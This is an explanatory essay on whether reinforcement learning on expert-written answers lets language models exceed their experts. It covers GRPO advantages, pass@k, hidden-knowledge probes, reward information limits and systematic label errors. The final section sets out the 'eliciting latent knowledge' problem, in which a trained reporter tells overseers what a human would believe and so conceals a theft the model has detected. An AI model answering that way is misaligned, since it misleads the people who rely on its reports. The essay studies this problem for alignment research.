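# Whether reinforcement learning on expert-written answers can draw out knowledge the experts lack

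## Training on expert-written answers, and what going beyond the experts would mean

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text and writes by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts the next piece well across an enormous body of text by many authors. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce chosen answers word by word, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing a document. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each a number, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

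In reference-matched reinforcement learning, a common form of the method, an expert writes a reference answer for each training question, and the reward depends on how well the model's answer matches it. The reference is the only thing in the procedure that separates right from wrong, but the model's pretraining covered far more text than any expert has read. The training might produce a model more accurate than the experts who wrote the references, or one that only reaches their level and repeats their mistakes.

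### One step of training

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most straightforward published examples of reinforcement learning on expert-written answers. The researchers' main source was a collection of 638,000 college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects, with answers by domain experts. They removed the multiple-choice options, so that each question had a free-form answer, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 of these pairs. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for producing answers.

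In each training step, the policy receives a question without its reference answer and writes several answers, which differ because the sampling is random. A grader then compares each answer with the reference. In most of Su and colleagues' runs, the grader was a second language model, which saw the question, the reference and the last step of the policy's answer, and judged whether that last step matched the reference. Other teams use a fixed rule. Still others, such as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, reward the policy's reasoning according to how probable it makes the reference. When the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

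The scores now have to become a change in the policy. A widely used method for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used again for the reasoning model of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a group of $G$ answers to one question, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

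Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, roughly in proportion to the advantage's size. (Most versions also limit the size of each change and penalize drift away from an earlier copy of the model.)

DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question for *DeepSeek-R1*. If 4 of the 16 match the reference and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each match has an advantage of 1.73 and each miss has one of −0.58. If only one answer matches, its advantage is 3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of a match is always the square root of the ratio of misses to matches. Training therefore reinforces a match more strongly the rarer it is, even if the policy reached it by luck.

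If instead all 16 answers match, or none does, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question contributes nothing. This happens often. If the policy matches with probability $p$, all $G$ answers in a group get the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) computes this for one badly degraded model, which succeeds 2% of the time, and gets about 85% for groups of 8. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in an ordinary run on competition mathematics, also with groups of 8, 58.77% of 16,882 training steps carried no reward signal, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. GRPO thus learns only from questions on which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) puts it. If an expert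 writes down something entirely new to the policy and no sampled answer ever matches it, right-or-wrong scoring teaches the policy none of it.

### Why this is not imitation

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each word the expert wrote, regardless of what the policy would have written by itself. In *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison, fine-tuning trains on the given answers and weights all of their text equally, while GRPO trains on text sampled from the current policy and weights it by the advantage. GRPO uses the reference answer only for scoring and never trains the policy to copy the expert's phrasing or reasoning, so two answers that reach the same result by different routes can earn the same reward.

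*DeepSeek-R1* argues that training a model to replicate human reasoning leaves its performance "inherently capped" by the human examples. DeepSeek's researchers therefore rewarded correct final answers and did not constrain the reasoning. Their argument doesn't settle the harder question of whether the final answers also cap performance.

In practice, reinforcement learning can do much better than fine-tuning. On school mathematics, the untrained model in Su and colleagues' experiments matched the reference 43.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on the references raised this to 45.7%, and the best reinforcement learning run on the same amount of data raised it to 63.0%. On the college exams, the figures were 15.0%, 23.1% and 31.2%. The comparison somewhat favors reinforcement learning, because the references used for fine-tuning had no worked reasoning and so gave the model no good demonstrations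 of how to reach the answers. All these figures measure agreement with the references, so they can't show that the model surpassed the people who wrote the references.

### Latent ability and how to look for it

In a gain like the one from 43.4% to 63.0%, training may have taught the model something new, or it may have elicited a latent ability. A latent ability is something a pretrained model can do, or has stored, but does not show when simply asked, and elicitation is getting the model to show it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent ability may be indistinguishable from an absent one before training if one compares only what models do when asked. Knowing the training method does not settle which of the two happened. Fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can pass on behaviour the model would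 never have produced, and reinforcement learning can merely amplify what was already there, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues.

The usual probe is to ask many times. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it on Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, with 164 handwritten problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample each, and 70.2% when it had 100 tries per problem. To estimate the figure they drew $n$ samples per problem (200 in their case), counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged

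$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. The fraction being subtracted is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong.

A made-up test of ten questions shows how to read the numbers. Say a model is always right on four of them, right one time in twenty on another four, and never right on the last two. Its pass@1 is 42%. Its pass@64 is about 78%, because 64 tries at a 5% chance succeed at least once 96% of the time. Now suppose training makes the four shaky questions reliable. Pass@1 almost doubles, to 80%, while pass@64 barely moves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reads such a pattern as a sign that training has shifted probability among answers the model could already reach. If one of the two hopeless questions became solvable under the same number of tries, the reachable set itself would have grown.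 (Researchers dispute how often that happens.)

Pass@k has two limits as a probe. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and more tries make this more likely, so Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read through samples of the reasoning by hand in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Pass@k also compares a model with the same model before reinforcement learning, not with the experts. A model that learned nothing new from reinforcement learning could still end up more accurate than the experts who wrote the reference answers, if it had already learned what they lack in pretraining.

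### Four possible outcomes

Comparing the trained model with its experts takes more care than the phrase "better than the experts" suggests. Imagine 100 questions whose true answers somebody has established independently, and two reference authors. Each author is right on 70. On 90 questions at least one of them is right, and on 10 both are wrong. Training could then end in four ways:

- The model falls below the authors, with fewer than 70 correct answers.
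- It reaches their level, with about 70.
- It beats either author alone, say with 80, but every correct answer is one that at least one author knew.
- It is also right on some of the 10 questions that defeated both.

The last outcome depends on which questions the model gets right, so it may not be visible in the total score. If a model gets 72 answers right, five of them might be ones that neither author could have given.

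*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model outperforming every expert who produced its training data, and shows that a model trained by imitation on chess games can sometimes do so. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. A model can average away errors that differ from expert to expert, answer each question as the relevant specialist would, or combine facts held by different experts into an answer that none of them had. In the first two cases, it stays within what the experts jointly know. These categories also apply to reinforcement learning, but the results may not, because the second paper's experts were simulated and its models learned by imitation.

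Even the last outcome would not put a model beyond all humans. Only a handful of people write the reference answers, while an enormous number wrote the pretraining text, and Abreu and colleagues stress that a model trained on such text mimics a group rather than a person. Suppose a general practitioner writes a reference answer on a rare disease and gets the treatment wrong, while a dozen specialist articles in the pretraining data have it right. A model that gives the specialists' answer has gone beyond its reference author but is at best level with the specialists. Most of the debate is about this modest sense of "beyond".

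### Why the references cannot settle it

Suppose 10 of the 100 reference answers on a test are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score 90%, because it disagrees with those 10. Scoring higher requires matching some of the wrong references, and a model that repeats every reference answer will score 100%. A model can also score 90% with a true accuracy of 80%, by matching 80 of the 90 correct references and all 10 wrong ones.

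*TamilEOT* (2026), a study of software that detects when someone on a phone call has finished talking, makes this calculation on real data. It estimates that its labels are 97.1% accurate and notes that a score much higher than that would mean agreeing with labelling errors. The estimate rests on 197 clips that one person checked by ear, and three of that person's verdicts turned out to be wrong.

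The 10% in the example is plausible. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions for language models, and found 16 with an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. Others had more than one defensible answer. According to the paper, the reference answer to a question about metal fatigue assumes a limit of $10^7$ load cycles, although $10^6$ is equally standard, so a model that uses $10^6$ is marked wrong. Older and easier tests have the same problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cleaned up a set of popular tests and found that, on the majority of them, most of the supposed model errors came from wrong labels or bad questions.

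Holding back some questions for testing, the standard precaution in machine learning, does not help here. If the same experts wrote the reference answers for both training and testing, their systematic errors (errors one could predict from the question) appear in both, and a model that learned those errors in training gains marks for repeating them on the test. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) describes earlier work in which higher-capacity models reproduced systematic label errors.

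Showing that a model exceeds the experts who wrote its reference answers requires a standard of truth that does not come from them. Better-informed experts can re-examine the disputed answers. For programming, Chen and colleagues ran the code and judged it by whether it passed tests, because many different programs can do the same job and resemblance to a reference solution cannot account for them all. Tests can also miss errors. According to *BigO(Bench)*, a stricter set of tests for the same problems later cut reported pass@k by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%. Many reported gains from training models to match reference answers are gains in agreement with those answers, which is a different criterion from factual correctness. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) asks benchmark makers to specify which of the two their labels capture.

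### The two positions

On one view, training a model to match expert-written answers mostly draws out knowledge it already has from pretraining. The expert answers need only be right often enough to favour careful, accurate answers over careless ones. The trained model can then be right where the expert would have been wrong.

The opposing view is that the reward is highest for the answer the expert would have given, whether or not it is true. If experts err in predictable ways, the policy can learn to make the same errors. An answer better than the expert's is scored as wrong, and training makes it less likely. On this view, such training leads the policy to the experts' own level.

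## The case that matching draws out knowledge the experts do not have

The optimistic view rests on a general account of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Nathan Lambert, who helps build open language models, describes it in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". He compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving aerodynamics and systems. The best teams gain more within a season than from one chassis to the next. Lambert's group raised a small model's average test score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

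Lambert's best evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Developers had fine-tuned models for mathematics on as many as 14.3 million worked examples, and reinforcement learning on only a few thousand problems then produced much better results. He concludes that reinforcement learning strengthened behaviours already latent in the model.

The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed an earlier and stronger version, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it a style of answering. Lambert rejects this version because reinforcement learning changes how a model works through a problem as well as how it sounds. He also grants that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new.

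None of this yet implies that a model can surpass the people who wrote its reference answers. That conclusion needs three premises:

- The model has stored knowledge that it does not show when simply asked.
- The rewards carry too little information to supply the content of better answers, so most of that content must come from the model.
- What the rewards teach is a general habit, such as recalling related facts before answering, and the habit also works on questions the experts never answered or would get wrong.

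The general practitioner in the earlier example wrote a reference answer that names the wrong treatment for a rare disease. On most questions, though, careful recall leads to the answer she wrote, so training the model to match her answers rewards careful recall. When a user later asks about the rare disease, the model recalls with the same care and gives the treatment from the specialist articles in its pretraining data.

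### Knowledge that a plain question misses

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave hidden knowledge a measurable definition. For each question $q$ they collected correct and incorrect answers and scored every answer by some method $S$. The model's knowledge, relative to that method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

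Here $\Omega$ contains every pairing of a correct answer $a$ with an incorrect answer $\tilde a$. Some methods rank answers using only what an outsider can observe, such as the probability the model gives to an answer. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. If the probe ranks answers better than every outside method, the model has hidden knowledge.

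They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The probe beat the best outside method for all three models, by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. In 1,000 tries, Gemma sometimes wrote "Volvo" but never the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", which the probe ranked first.

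On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. This result supports the elicitation argument but also poses a problem for it. An answer that does not appear in 1,000 samples is very unlikely to appear in a group of 16, so right-or-wrong rewards would almost never have a correct answer to reinforce. Such rewards are therefore unlikely to draw out this knowledge unless something first makes the model more likely to produce the correct answer.

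Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested much larger models without needing access to their internals. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and let it continue, or they ended the passage with a question. To check whether the model could recall the fact, they asked for it without the passage, in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

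By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read articles and 99.5% of those from the most-read. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

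The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two prompts full of hints, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four bare questions. Developers also take care to include Wikipedia in pretraining, so the share of stored facts may be lower for a specialist's field. The researchers also looked only for true statements. A model trained on a dozen good articles about a rare disease may also have seen the general practitioner's mistake many times in its training data, so even if it stored the truth, it might not give the true answer when the two conflict.

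### How reasoning brings stored facts within reach

Many current models write a passage of reasoning before they answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that this matters a good deal even for questions with nothing to work out, such as who was the tenth king of Nepal.

The experiments used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a checked set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which builds its questions from simple templates. With up to 100 samples per question, pass@k was higher with reasoning on for every model and both sets. The advantage often grew with $k$, whereas comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics usually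 show gains that fade as $k$ grows. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of $k$. Questions that need several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that reasoning helped with recall and not with breaking problems down.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from its length alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, before the model answered. Single-try accuracy rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the model apparently uses the extra text for additional computation, regardless of its content. But the filler never matched real reasoning, and on SimpleQA-Verified accuracy fell again when the filler exceeded about 2,000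 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write).

Recalled facts explain most of the remaining gain from reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each passage of reasoning and removed those that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave the remaining facts to the model with reasoning turned off. This list recovered most of the gain in pass@k and did considerably better than meaningless text of similar length. On the Nepal question, the model without reasoning named the wrong king, but it named the right one when given the names of the first nine.

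However, passages with false facts led to correct answers less often. On SimpleQA-Verified, the rate was 41.4% for passages that contained only correct facts and 26.4% for those with at least one false fact. A difference remained when the researchers compared passages written for the same question. In a simulation, keeping only the passages whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. This gives the elicitation view a plausible mechanism. If the reference is right, a reward for matching it will tend to favour reasoning that recalls true facts, even though the reward does not depend directly on the reasoning.

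Luck could explain part of the pass@k result. One of the paper's examples asks what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Gemini answered 2019 without reasoning and correctly answered 2018 with reasoning. A model that knew only the decade and picked a year at random would be right one time in ten, and would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

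Luck does not seem to be the main explanation. Accuracy on a single try rose too, and extra attempts cannot inflate that figure. Calderon and colleagues also found that when models built for reasoning used it, they gave the correct answer in a larger share of their attempts at the same question. In those models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts they had not stored. If reasoning only improved guessing, we would expect it to help more evenly across the two groups of facts.

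### How little the rewards can carry

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. *STRIDE* (2026) writes the limit on a right-or-wrong reward $R$ as

$$I(R;Z) \le H(R) \le 1 \text{ bit}$$

where $Z$ is the correct reasoning, $I(R;Z)$ is what the reward reveals about it, and $H(R)$ is the reward's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The entropy reaches one bit only when the policy succeeds half the time. It is 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25%, and 0.14 bits at 2%. So 4,000 rewards convey at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, which is enough to store 500 characters of plain English. A textbook would need about a thousand times as much.

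The true figure is often lower still, because rewards for the same question overlap. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers that contain only three different results. The rewards can show which of the three the expert wrote, or that she wrote none of them. With only four possibilities, the rewards carry at most two bits, not 16.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts an upper limit on the information that rewards conveyed in an actual training run. The company's researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, the rewards conveyed at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. If rewards convey so little, a small number of parameters should be able to absorb it. So the researchers froze the model's own parameters and trained only an add-on with about 3 million parameters, which reached the same peak performance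 as training the whole model. By the same count, the rewards in the much larger run behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, conveyed at most 5.3 million bits.

How much information does a pretrained model need in order to do a task well? Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this question into a quantity that researchers can estimate. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

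$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program may contain training examples, parameter changes or a prompt, so the measure puts three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis on one scale. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance.

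Before post-training, though, models often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach the best performance, while after it far shorter programs were enough. These lengths are all upper limits, since nobody can compute the shortest program. Still, they are consistent with post-training adding a good deal to what a few kilobytes can draw out.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, offers an explanation for why so few bits of reward have such a large effect. Every token of pretraining conveys some information, but most of it is irrelevant to success at any given task, whereas each bit of reward is about that success. The essay concludes that reinforcement learning works when the pretrained model needs to change by only a few bits, and fails when it would need to learn a great deal, such as a language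 from scratch. This fits Lambert's account well.

The bit count makes it very unlikely that right-or-wrong rewards dictate the content of thousands of better answers, but it is much weaker evidence against their steering the model toward the experts' opinions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes a related point about choosing among finished training runs: picking one of eight can introduce at most three bits about the grader, yet that choice can go with a large difference in score. A few thousand bits are plenty to choose between short instructions such as "answer as a careful specialist would" and "answer as the typical exam author would", and a model that has read a great deal of text by both kinds of author already has the material to follow either. The content would come from the model in both cases, but only the careful specialist's answers would be better than the expert's.

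### Whether the habit carries over

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested directly whether training on reference answers improves recall in general. They first found that models do not recall as well as they could by default. Adding "think step by step" to the question raised scores on two sets of factual questions by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but it lowered the mathematics scores of three of the four models.

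They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers. An answer earned 1 if it matched a reference exactly, 0.5 if it only contained one, and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 if the format was wrong. The reward did not depend on the reasoning. Training ran for 1,240 steps with 256 answers per step, or about 317,000 rewards, close to the number in Thinking Machines' mathematics run.

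For comparison, Ma and Hewitt also fine-tuned the original model on its own reasoning passages that had led to correct answers. The table gives the percentage of questions for which a short phrase taken from the model's answer contained a reference answer or, for StrategyQA, matched one exactly.

| Test set | Before training | Fine-tuned on its own correct reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
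|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |

The model improved on sets it had never trained on, and by more than fine-tuning achieved. That is real evidence for a general habit. But the gain shrinks from 9.9 points on TriviaQA to 4.2 on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and to 2.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. On SimpleQA it is 0.6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model that is to correct an expert will usually need obscure facts. (Exact matches rose much more, for instance from 6.0% to 18.2% on Natural Questions, but much of that probably reflects shorter answers.)

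It is also unclear what the habit is. The average length of the reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt saw no clear improvement in its quality. Where training turned a wrong answer into a right one, the right answer often just appeared earlier, and sometimes the model seemed only to guess more accurately. That could still be useful, since a model that is better at picking the true answer from its candidates has learned something general, but it falls short of the careful recall that the argument describes.

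The philosopher Toby Ord draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same bit count. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimates that a model may get a millionth as much information per unit of computation from reinforcement learning on long tasks as from pretraining. He suggests that, as a result, models become very good at what developers train them on but improve little elsewhere. He cites DeepMind's work on Atari games, in which learning one game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. Ord presents this as a hypothesis and warns that such arguments may carry less weight than they first seem to. Ma and Hewitt's results fall between his expectation and the elicitation view. The gains spread to other sets of questions, and to some extent even to mathematics, but were largest on the set used in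 training.

Trivia is also an easy case because anyone can look up the answers, so the reference is usually true and the reward favors answers that agree with the model's stored knowledge. A physician's reference answer about a difficult diagnosis is a judgement, and the physician may make the same mistake in every similar case. The elicitation argument is about what a model does when its knowledge and the reference disagree. Ma and Hewitt measured agreement with references throughout, so their results cannot show whether training made the model more accurate on questions whose references were wrong.

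A broad store of facts is also different from depth in one field. The recall studies mostly asked for single facts that somebody had written down, such as a record label, a year or the site of a first concert. A cardiologist choosing between two drugs for a patient with failing kidneys draws on trial results, but also on hundreds of earlier patients whom no article describes. Better recall can supply a trial result she has never read, but not experience that never reached the pretraining text. In Calderon and colleagues' data, reasoning rarely made up for facts that a model had not stored. The elicitation argument is therefore most convincing where an expert has missed something that others have published, and much weaker where she has misjudged a case that nobody has written about.

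## The case that matching pulls a model toward its experts' level

Even when a model can recall the right answer, training on reference answers may teach it to say something else. The reward depends on whether the model's answer agrees with the expert's, so a correct answer gets no reward when the expert is wrong.

Suppose the expert answered 80 of 100 training questions correctly. The model can answer those 80 and 10 of the others correctly, and on the remaining 10 its wrong answers differ from the expert's. If the model answers as truthfully as it can, it agrees with the expert on 80 questions, so its average reward is 0.80 while its accuracy is 0.90. If it copies the expert every time, its average reward rises to 1.00 and its accuracy falls to 0.80.

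The same thing happens within a single training step. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to one of the 10 questions on which it could correct the expert, and 12 are true while 4 repeat her mistake. GRPO gives each mistaken answer an advantage of 1.73 and each true one −0.58, so the step makes the policy less likely to answer that question correctly.

A superhuman Go player might score badly under such a rule. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, with a reward for winning, and became far better than any human. The essay *A ceiling for human expertise* points to a figure in DeepMind's 2017 paper showing that the system's first choice matched the professional's move in at most about half of positions. If DeepMind had rewarded agreement with professionals, the stronger player would have lost about half the available reward. Some of those disagreements were probably between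 equally good moves, which would put the professionals' error rate below 50%, but a matching rule would have penalized those disagreements too.

Defenders of elicitation can reply that a wrong reference has no effect unless the policy sometimes writes the same wrong answer. If none of the 16 answers repeats the expert's mistake, every reward is zero and the question does not change the policy. This protects the model well against mistakes peculiar to one expert, such as a misread laboratory value, but less well against popular misconceptions, which also appear in the pretraining text. If the policy repeats a misconception once in 100 answers, about 15% of groups of 16 will include it, and a single match in a group gets an advantage of 3.87.

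### Errors that a model can predict

A policy could earn the full reward on the example's training questions by memorizing the expert's 20 wrong answers, but this would not help it on 100 new questions. To copy her there, it would have to predict what she would get wrong from the question alone.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes such systematic errors from random ones, which vary unpredictably from item to item. The reward treats the two very differently. With right-or-wrong scoring, the expected reward for giving answer $y$ to question $x$ is

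$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, y] = P(\text{reference} = y \mid x)$$

so the best-paid answer is whichever one the expert is most likely to have written. Suppose the expert slips at random on 20% of questions of every kind. A true answer then has an expected reward of 0.8, and no wrong answer can have more than 0.2. The policy that earns the most is truthful on every question, although a fifth of the references are wrong. Now suppose she believes that a certain drug is safe for patients with failing kidneys, and wrongly recommends it in 90% of such cases. For those patients, the wrong drug has an expected reward of 0.9 and the right one at most 0.1.

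Most real experts make both kinds of error. Suppose that of the 10 errors the model could correct, 6 follow from the mistaken belief about kidneys and 4 are slips. On 100 similar new questions, a policy that has learned the belief agrees with the expert 86 times instead of 80, but its accuracy is 84% instead of 90%. How often an expert errs therefore matters less than whether her errors fall on a recognizable kind of question and lead to the same wrong answer each time. The true answer still earns the most reward if an expert is wrong at random 40% of the time, but on kidney questions it doesn't if she is wrong only 5% of the time and always because of her belief about kidneys.

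The two views disagree largely about how much expert error is of this predictable kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, holds that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes and questions the passage in which he says this. If he is right, a model that learns human feedback faithfully also learns the errors.

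*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) borrows from survey research to divide labelling errors into parts that come from the item, the person labelling it and the circumstances. A policy can learn that experts go wrong on a certain kind of question because its input includes the item, but nothing in that input shows that the author was tired that afternoon. It can learn a person's habits if they appear regularly in the references, as they would if a single physician wrote them all or if all the writers learned the same habits from one textbook.

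Predictable errors are also harder to find. A developer might look for wrong references by checking where a model disagrees with them. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) warns that this works less well for systematic errors, because the model and the annotators may misread the same kinds of items and so agree.

The most predictable errors are those that everyone in a field shares. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, imagine training a system on the thoughts and expert answers of earlier times. It might have explained a physical problem by spirits five thousand years ago, by God a thousand years ago, and by Newton's mechanics three hundred years ago. They argue that people got past each view by experimenting on the world, and that a model which only matches expert answers may inherit its experts' false assumptions. They also say that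 when a human judges answers without seeing their consequences, the system usually hits an "impenetrable ceiling", because it cannot discover strategies that the judge undervalues.

They propose instead taking rewards from outcomes, such as a patient's resting heart rate or the measured strength of a new material. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system. AlphaProof's reward does not depend on an expert's opinion.

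The historical example is weaker evidence against the elicitation view than it seems. A model from five thousand years ago would have had no better explanation to draw out, because its pretraining text and its reference answers would both have relied on spirits. The example does support the claim that a model cannot get beyond the knowledge of its era by matching answers. The general practitioner's case is different, because specialists have already published the right treatment and the model has read it. The question there is still whether her mistakes are regular enough for the model to learn.

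### Two models that fit the same answers

The 100-question example depends on some of the reference answers being wrong. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue that a model can learn to simulate its teachers even if every training answer is correct.

They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of it predicts what a camera in the vault will show after a series of actions. To predict well, this part must somehow represent what is happening in the room, including whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. The developers then train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Since people cannot judge complicated cases, the developers train it only on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

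Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A human simulator says what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers are identical on the simple cases. But if a thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator says that the diamond is safe. A language model trained on the general practitioner's answers could likewise have learned to state either what it has stored about a disease or what she would write.

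If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator fits it better than the direct translator, because it reproduces them. With perfect data the two fit equally well, and the outcome depends on which kinds of solution the training procedure tends to find. The direct translator may be simpler, since it needs only a dictionary between the model's concepts and ours, whereas the human simulator needs an account of how people reason. But a larger model with stranger concepts needs a longer dictionary, while the account of human reasoning doesn't have to grow. The direct translator might also save computation by reusing what the predictor has already computed, but Christiano and his co-authors find cases in which that advantage disappears too.

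They also point out that a predictor that has to anticipate human behaviour already contains a model of people, which a reporter could reuse. This applies especially to language models, because they spend their pretraining predicting what people write. A few thousand bits of reward could therefore be enough to make one answer as a typical exam author would.

The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, later held a contest for ways to favour the direct translator. One idea in *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. But a human simulator could also earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers, which would vary its answers without reporting any of the predictor's knowledge.

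Such counterexamples show only that a proposal could fail. Christiano and colleagues look for strategies that work in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, and they do not estimate how often that situation would arise. They even find it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions leads to honest answers on hard ones, because the model already understands the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer.

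They are also fairly hopeful about mistakes in the data. If a learner needs only 10,000 examples to become a direct translator, they reason, it can clearly tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, and developers could relabel or discard the few examples that push it away from direct translation. But expert-written references contain far more errors than that. The check of physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam found errors in 16 of 99. Relabelling also requires someone who knows better than the original author.

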